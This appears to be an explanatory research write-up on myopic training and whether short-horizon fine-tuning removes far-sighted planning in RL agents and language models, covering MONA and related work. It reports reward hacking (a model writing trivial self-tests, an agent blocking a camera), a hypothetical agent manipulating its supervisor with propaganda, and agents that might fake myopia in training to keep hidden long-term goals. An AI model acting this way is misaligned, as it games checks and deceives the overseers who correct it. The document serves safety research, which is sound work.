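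Q-Manipulation learned much faster than the alternatives, and in deterministic worlds it often found the best policy before any new training. This is weak evidence that the old Q-functions helped, because in a deterministic world the best policy can be planned without them from the information the method needs to tighten its limits: the rewards and which states each action can lead to. The old values matter more when actions have several possible outcomes, but the method's advantage was smaller there. The method also works only with discrete states and actions, and its limits are only approximate if the rewards combine nonlinearly.

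### Reusing only short stretches of old behavior

An old policy trained for a different goal may still have useful skills, such as reaching for an object. *On the Value of Myopic Behavior in Policy Reuse* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for reusing these skills. Each episode is divided into ten equal stretches, and at the start of each one the agent chooses whether its new policy or one of the old ones acts next. It rates the new policy by a long-horizon Q-value and each old policy by a short-horizon one, adds a small bonus for policies it has seldom tried, and picks the highest. If a stretch lasts 50 steps, for example, a short-horizon discount factor (gamma) of about 0.91 would give almost no weight to rewards after the stretch ends.

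The agent learns all these Q-values from new data under the new reward, so it reuses the old policies but not their old value estimates. As the new policy improves, its values rise and the agent chooses the old policies less often, so no separate schedule is needed to phase them out.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on three maze tasks and 12 robot-arm tasks. For the arm tasks, it had old policies for reaching, pushing, and pick-and-place. It was the only method in the comparison that beat training from scratch on every task. It also identified useful policies that a person might have overlooked. For example, to push an object past a wall, it relied most on the pick-and-place policy, which worked better there than the pushing policy.

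Xu and colleagues rate the old policies over a short horizon, while the new policy trains on the full long-horizon objective. When they rated the old policies over the long horizon too, performance fell clearly. One likely reason is that a long-horizon value assumes the old policy stays in control, but it acts for only one stretch. Because their rewards are never negative, a longer horizon also raises the old policies' ratings and makes the agent choose them more often. The test doesn't separate these two effects.

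## Whether short-horizon fine-tuning makes a long-horizon agent myopic

A developer might shorten an agent's horizon for safety rather than performance. An agent that maximizes only its next reward gains nothing from a plan whose reward comes many steps later, such as a plan to tamper with the sensor that measures its success. Training with a discount factor (gamma) of 0 reinforces each action based only on the next reward. But if the agent first learned with a long horizon, fine-tuning it with a gamma of 0 may not undo what it learned.

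### Three meanings of "myopic"

Researchers use "myopic" for the training signal, for the agent's behavior and for the reasoning behind it.

- Myopic training reinforces an action only by its immediate or near-term reward. Setting gamma to 0 is enough to make training myopic.
- An agent behaves myopically if it never gives up immediate reward to get more later.
- An agent reasons myopically if it doesn't predict later consequences when it chooses an action. Researchers often call this myopic cognition.

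In the first fork from Samiei and colleagues, an agent's table holds values of 10 for left and 131.22 for right, so the agent turns right, giving up 10 now for 200 later. Its behavior is far-sighted, but at the fork it only compares two stored numbers. Another agent might turn right because it uses a map to predict the reward of 200. An experimenter could tell them apart by removing the 200 and showing both agents the change. The agent with the map would turn left next time, while the agent with the table would keep turning right until new updates lowered the stored value for right.

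Some authors measure myopia in other units. *Non-myopia stories*, a collection of reasons why an AI might come to care about the long term, calls a model myopic if it cares only about the current training episode, which can last many steps. For a language model, the unit can be a single token.

### How immediate feedback can teach far-sighted behavior

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that myopic training does not in itself prevent dangerous long-term plans. His argument has four steps:

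1. With a gamma of 0, later rewards don't reinforce earlier actions. To train an agent for a long task, the supervisor must therefore put an estimate of each action's later value into the immediate feedback.
2. If the supervisor knew the right reward function, the ideal feedback for an action would be its optimal Q-value, which already counts everything that follows.
3. An agent that maximizes this feedback one step at a time takes the same actions as an agent that maximizes the reward over a long horizon.
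4. If planning helps one of these agents to estimate the Q-values, it helps the other too, so both kinds of training can favor an agent that plans.

At the fork, an agent with a gamma of 0 receives feedback of 10 for turning left and 131.22 for turning right. It learns to turn right, so its behavior is not myopic even though its training is.

Ngo also shows that any immediate feedback M(s, a) is the optimal Q-function for some reward:

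R = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

For turning right at the fork, this gives 131.22 − 0.9 × 145.8 = 0, which is the actual reward for that step. A developer can therefore convert immediate feedback into a reward for long-horizon training without changing which policy is best.

The argument is stronger for behavior than for reasoning, because in a small task an agent could memorize the ideal feedback for every state and never plan. It also depends on feedback that accounts for later consequences. If a developer fine-tunes an agent on the ordinary reward with a gamma of 0, the training signal doesn't favor the right branch of the fork, so any preference for that branch must come from elsewhere, such as the earlier training.

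Ngo adds that myopic training makes supervision much harder. A simple program can check who won a game of Go, but immediate feedback requires a supervisor who can judge every move. An agent could also manipulate that supervisor. For example, an agent might write a novel one paragraph at a time and plan to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest, and the predicted propaganda might persuade the supervisor to approve the paragraph.

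### What errors in the feedback can do

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic reasoning, and that a supervisor with perfect feedback could use either kind of training. He defended myopic training because, he argued, a small error in a reward function can make a catastrophic strategy the best one, while a small error in the approval of individual actions is unlikely to. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points. Shah argued that a person judging each action would not have approved of the circling.

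As with any change of reward, a shorter horizon limits how far the values can be off. A reward error of 0.1 per step can shift a value by 10 when gamma is 0.99, but by only 0.1 when gamma is 0.

Ngo answered that this protection disappears if the supervisor calculates approval from outcomes. A supervisor who overrates a state by 0.1 per step, and discounts future value with a gamma of 0.99, overrates staying there by the full 10. A supervisor who wrongly thinks a state many steps ahead is good will approve of every action that leads to it. Ngo expects supervisors will have to judge actions by their outcomes if they want agents that can find new strategies for difficult tasks.

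They therefore disagreed mainly about whether people can judge an action without estimating its outcome. Shah thought they often can, because people follow habits and rules more than they calculate consequences. He also expected the supervisor to be more capable than the agent, for example with the help of other AI systems.

If the feedback is an old agent's value function, Ngo's answer clearly applies, because each value it gives is a long-horizon prediction of outcomes. The new agent then receives the old agent's prediction errors in full, however short its own horizon is.

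### Short episodes and long-term goals

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training to gain power, discusses developers who deliberately use short episodes to teach long-term goals. Suppose a company wants an AI that increases its profit over the next year. The company can't wait a year for each reward, so it rewards actions that seem likely to raise profit later. The AI may learn only to impress the people who assess it, or it may come to care about later profit for its own sake, a goal that extends beyond anything the training measured.

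Carlsmith considers such assessments risky partly because they are imprecise. An assessor may correctly predict that the company will succeed in three years without noticing that the plan also harms other people. The assessor would then reinforce harmful and harmless plans alike, while a reward based on the actual results could distinguish between them.

He also tentatively suspects that training on long episodes makes a model more used to reasoning about distant consequences and better at predicting them. Short-horizon fine-tuning would not necessarily remove those abilities. As Carlsmith points out, training penalizes a longer-term goal if it makes the model give up reward within the episode. At a gamma of 0, the relevant period is a single step, so training doesn't penalize a long-term goal unless it reduces the reward on that step.

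More worryingly, an agent that understands how its training works could take the immediate reward during fine-tuning so that the updates don't change its long-term goal, then pursue that goal afterward. It would look myopic in training while still reasoning about the long term. *Non-myopia stories* describes a related route, in which training makes a short-sighted model with the wrong goal more far-sighted because a far-sighted model would earn more reward by hiding that goal. These are hypotheses about capable future systems, and the small agents in most gamma experiments could not reason this way.

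### What MONA tested

Google DeepMind researchers, including Shah, turned myopic training with far-sighted feedback into a practical method. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to choose the action that maximizes

immediate reward + approval

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns undeserved reward through several steps that work only in combination, such as covering a camera and then breaking the rule the camera is used to enforce. Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be for the rest of the task.

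Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of Ngo's third step. If the approval equals the optimal value of the next state, a one-step agent learns the best long-horizon policy. This objective has the same form as one-step training with a frozen value function in the reward. To prevent reward hacking, they require that approval not depend on the action's actual outcome.

The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on simple Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. Gemini wrote ten tests for each problem, and a second language model rated whether the tests were valid and correct. Gemini then wrote a program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues told Gemini to act as a bad programmer because it otherwise had little left to learn. They trained it with ordinary reinforcement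 learning and with MONA, using the same rewards and ten random seeds for each.

After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was cheating. Asked to sort a list, for example, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less training reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests. Under MONA, the reward for passing the tests reinforced only the program, not the choice of easy tests.

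Easy tests can be just as correct as thorough ones, so MONA might have given the model no incentive to choose one over the other. Lindner, one of MONA's authors, gave a likely reason why it did in Filan's 2025 interview, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. The rating model was instructed to judge validity and correctness, but it probably also gave thorough tests higher ratings. The team did not try a rating based on correctness alone. Under such a rating, easy and thorough tests would score the same, and a model that had already learned to write easy ones might continue to do so.

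Another experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the intended behavior was to push in one box. The agent could cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

Farquhar and colleagues computed the approval from the value function of a policy that carried out the intended task perfectly. An action that the agent must later undo wastes two steps, so it earns about 0.02 less approval than direct progress. Such small differences can steer a one-step agent away from the camera, because the second box's reward doesn't reinforce the earlier detour. Random errors in the approval made the one-step agent less reliable. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task.

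*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) calculated the rates from the original team's published PPO results, then tested a program that had learned from examples how to give approval. One classifier estimated the probability of the intended behavior, another estimated the probability of cheating, and approval was the first estimate minus the second.

| Training | Cheating | Intended behavior |
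|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, approval from the intended policy | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best run with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The agent usually failed at the task, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

A third experiment, on a two-step decision task, gave the same contrast between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning. It also showed why approval must not come from actual outcomes. Multi-step reward hacking returned when Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model finish the task and used its result as the approval. In the extreme case, where an overseer lets the agent finish the task and uses the sum of the real rewards as the approval, MONA would become ordinary reinforcement learning again.

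Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step reward hacking but doesn't guarantee that the policy avoids it. An agent may find the first part of a hack because it happens to earn immediate reward, or a developer may have given the model a character that pursues hacks for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues also expect MONA to reduce performance. For example, an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning the move that AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and that surprised expert players, because the overseer would not have seen its value in advance.

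### Training MONA on an agent that already cheats

When Filan put Ngo's argument to Lindner, Lindner agreed that a policy that manipulates its overseer could be optimal under MONA, though he thought training was much less likely to produce such a policy because each step toward it would need approval. He also objected that Ngo's argument starts with a model that already makes long-term plans. But an agent first trained on a long horizon may already make such plans.

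The closest test of this is one of MONA's additional experiments, in which Farquhar and colleagues started PPO in the grid from a policy that always blocked the camera and cheated, then continued training with MONA. The agent stopped cheating and learned the intended behavior in about as many steps as an agent trained from scratch. They show the best of three runs and report that the others were similar.

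*MONA three month later*, an update from the MONA team, presents this as evidence that the method changes what training reinforces, in addition to guiding exploration. The agent cheated from the beginning and still changed, so the result doesn't depend on the agent happening never to try cheating.

The result shows that one-step training can remove a plan learned earlier, at least in a small world where the agent can revisit nearly every situation. It doesn't show that the agent became myopic, because MONA replaced one multi-step strategy with another. The approval it received came from a far-sighted policy, and the agent still had to walk to a box and push it several squares before earning anything. With a gamma of 0 and no approval, the agent would receive −0.01 for almost every action, so most of its choices would be tied, giving it no reason to stop cheating.

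The experiment also doesn't show what happened to the old value estimates. Farquhar and colleagues split the agent's experience into one-step episodes, so any inherited critic could act only as a baseline. They did not compare agents that inherited different parts of the old agent.

### What training at a gamma of 0 removes

The effect of short-horizon fine-tuning on a long-horizon agent depends on which parts the agent keeps. The table assumes that the fine-tuning reward is the ordinary immediate reward, except in the last row.

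| Inherited part | Effect of training at a gamma of 0 | Where its influence can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Q-values that choose the actions | Corrects them for every action the agent keeps trying | Undervalued actions it never tries, and states it no longer visits |
| Old target network | Drops out immediately, because the target is only the reward | Nowhere |
| Critic used by PPO | Stops biasing the actor immediately | Extra noise until the critic has adjusted |
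| Critic used by DDPG or SAC | Loses influence as it learns the new rewards | Actions and states with little new data |
| Actor | Changes where another action has a higher immediate reward | Ties and unvisited states |
| Stored transitions | Single steps contain no old values | Stored multi-step totals that used the old gamma |
| Old values in the reward or approval | No removal, because training reinforces them | Everywhere the added values affect the choice |

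Far-sighted behavior may survive most often because actions tie in value. In many tasks, the only reward comes at the end, so at a gamma of 0 most actions have the same value, and policy gradients don't push the actor to change most of its old behavior.

Fine-tuning can also make an agent stop visiting some states. An agent that learns to turn left at the fork no longer reaches the right branch. If someone later places it partway along that branch, it may still make the far-sighted choices it learned before, unless training on other states has changed those choices through shared weights.

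Fine-tuning changes an agent's choices more easily than it removes the agent's reasoning. At a gamma of 0, training does not penalize a network for merely keeping the ability to predict distant consequences. It weakens that ability only where using it reduces immediate reward, or where the network needs the same weights for something else. An agent could therefore behave myopically on every task it practised and still be able to plan.

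### A small test that some one-step learners fail

Even an agent trained only at a gamma of 0 can give up immediate reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous action. The table gives the reward for each step.

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
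|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more reward now but lowers the reward on the next step by 1. An agent should therefore cooperate if its gamma is above 0.5 and defect if it is below. The agent can't see its previous action.

With a gamma of 0, a basic policy-gradient method almost always learned to defect, as intended. But in three of five runs, an agent trained by Q-learning with 10 percent random exploration kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time.

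This happens because the Q-values ignore the previous action, which affects the reward. While the agent mostly cooperates, cooperation usually follows cooperation and earns 0. An occasional defection earns 0.5, and after enough of these the agent switches to defecting. Defection then usually follows defection and earns −0.5, so its value soon falls below the value stored for cooperation, and the agent switches back. The agent behaves as if the next step mattered to it, although its objective excludes future rewards and it doesn't plan ahead.

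Population-based training also produced cooperation. Each agent learned at a gamma of 0, but the training replaced weaker agents with copies of the best ones, which favored agents that had benefited from their own earlier cooperation. *Non-myopia stories* suggests that developers may have a similar, weaker effect when they adjust training settings. For example, a developer who fine-tunes at a gamma of 0 but keeps the version with the best total score is still selecting for long-term results.

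The game used by Krueger and colleagues would suit a test of this question, although they did not start from long-horizon agents. Suppose an agent can see its previous action and inherits a table of action values from training at a gamma of 0.9. After cooperating, it values cooperation at 0 and defection at −0.4. The correct values at a gamma of 0 are 0 and 0.5. A greedy agent keeps cooperating and receives the 0 it expects, so it never learns that defection is now better. With a step size of 0.1, trying defection six times would be enough to make it switch.

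### Tests in language models

In a forum post, Evan Murphy and Megan describe an early attempt to test language models directly for myopia. They reasoned that training on whole answers might teach a model to accept a less likely next token if it leads to a better answer. They told InstructGPT models to choose at random between options A and B, one a friendly greeting and the other offensive or false. A model that picked the friendly option's letter more often might be avoiding the text that would follow the other letter.

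Three of the four InstructGPT models favored the friendly option across 1,088 prompts, while the original GPT-3 models showed almost no preference. The InstructGPT models showed little preference on 1,122 control prompts, where both options were friendly or both were offensive.

Murphy and Megan later realized that the test can't distinguish myopic from non-myopic models. The options appear in the prompt, so a model could learn to avoid a letter next to offensive text without considering what it will write afterward. Most of these InstructGPT models had also learned by imitating human demonstrations and highly rated answers, rather than by reinforcement learning.

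They therefore proposed comparing two kinds of prompt, one where the letter alone is a complete answer and one where the model must also repeat the option's text. If a model avoids the offensive option more strongly when it has to write out the text, it is probably taking later tokens into account. They listed this experiment as in progress, and no results appear to have followed.

Such a test could show whether a model looks ahead, but not whether short-horizon fine-tuning would stop it from doing so. On-policy distillation comes closer to testing the effect of fine-tuning, because the students were trained with a discount factor (gamma) of 0 for each token, though their rewards came from a teacher that looked ahead.

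How myopic the training is also depends on the length of a step. In MONA's coding experiment, one step was a complete response of up to 4,096 tokens. The training was myopic between responses, but it could still reinforce early tokens based on the quality of the whole response. *MONA three month later* compares this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people usually rate a chatbot's responses one at a time. If a step is a whole response, many chatbots have already had myopic fine-tuning. That doesn't establish that they ignore how a response affects the rest of the conversation.

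### A proposed experiment

No one appears to have trained an agent on a long horizon, fine-tuned it at a gamma of 0 without far-sighted approval, and measured whether it became myopic. A proposed experiment could do this in a world with many forks, where one path gives more reward immediately and the other gives more later. The immediate reward lost by waiting would range from zero, where the paths tie on immediate reward, to most of the later reward. Some forks would involve penalties instead of gains, since inherited values that are too low are the hardest to correct.

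The researchers would train an actor-critic agent at a gamma of 0.99 until it reliably chose the better long-term path. They would then fine-tune four groups of agents at a gamma of 0, with the same reward and the same amount of experience. One group would keep the old actor and critic, one only the actor, one only the critic, and one neither. The researchers would close part of the world during fine-tuning so that the agents couldn't practise at forks they had already learned.

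The main measure would be how often an agent gives up immediate reward for a larger later one. At ties, the researchers would count how often it chooses the path with the larger later reward. For PPO, the results in the earlier sections suggest these predictions:

| Parts kept | Practised forks with a price | Practised ties | Closed forks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor and critic | Almost never waits | Old preference partly remains, with some random drift | Old preference may remain |
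| Actor only | Almost never waits | Old preference remains longer | Old preference may remain |
| Critic only | Almost never waits | No consistent preference | No consistent preference |
| Neither | Almost never waits | No consistent preference | No consistent preference |

The group with neither part is essential because an agent's learning algorithm can make it appear to care about the future, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Only a difference from this group would be evidence that the old training still has an effect.

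Repeating the experiment with SAC would show whether an old critic matters more when the actor is trained directly on its values. DQN has no separate actor, so researchers using it would compare inherited and new Q-networks. They could also reset only the last layer, to separate the effect of the old values from that of the features beneath them.

Two further tests could detect far-sightedness that doesn't show in the agent's ordinary choices. The researchers could change a later reward, let the agent observe the change and check whether its choice at the fork shifts before any new training. If it does, the agent is probably still predicting consequences. They could also raise gamma back to 0.99 and measure how quickly the agent resumes waiting for later rewards. If it recovers much faster than an agent without the long-horizon training, the fine-tuning suppressed the old behavior without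 erasing all the learning that supported it.

For a language model, researchers could replace the row of forks with a conversation. They would first train the model on the results of whole conversations, then fine-tune it on ratings of single responses. The test would use conversations in which a lower-rated response, such as a clarifying question, leads to a better result later. To avoid the problem with MONA's approval, the raters would have to judge each response only by its immediate usefulness.
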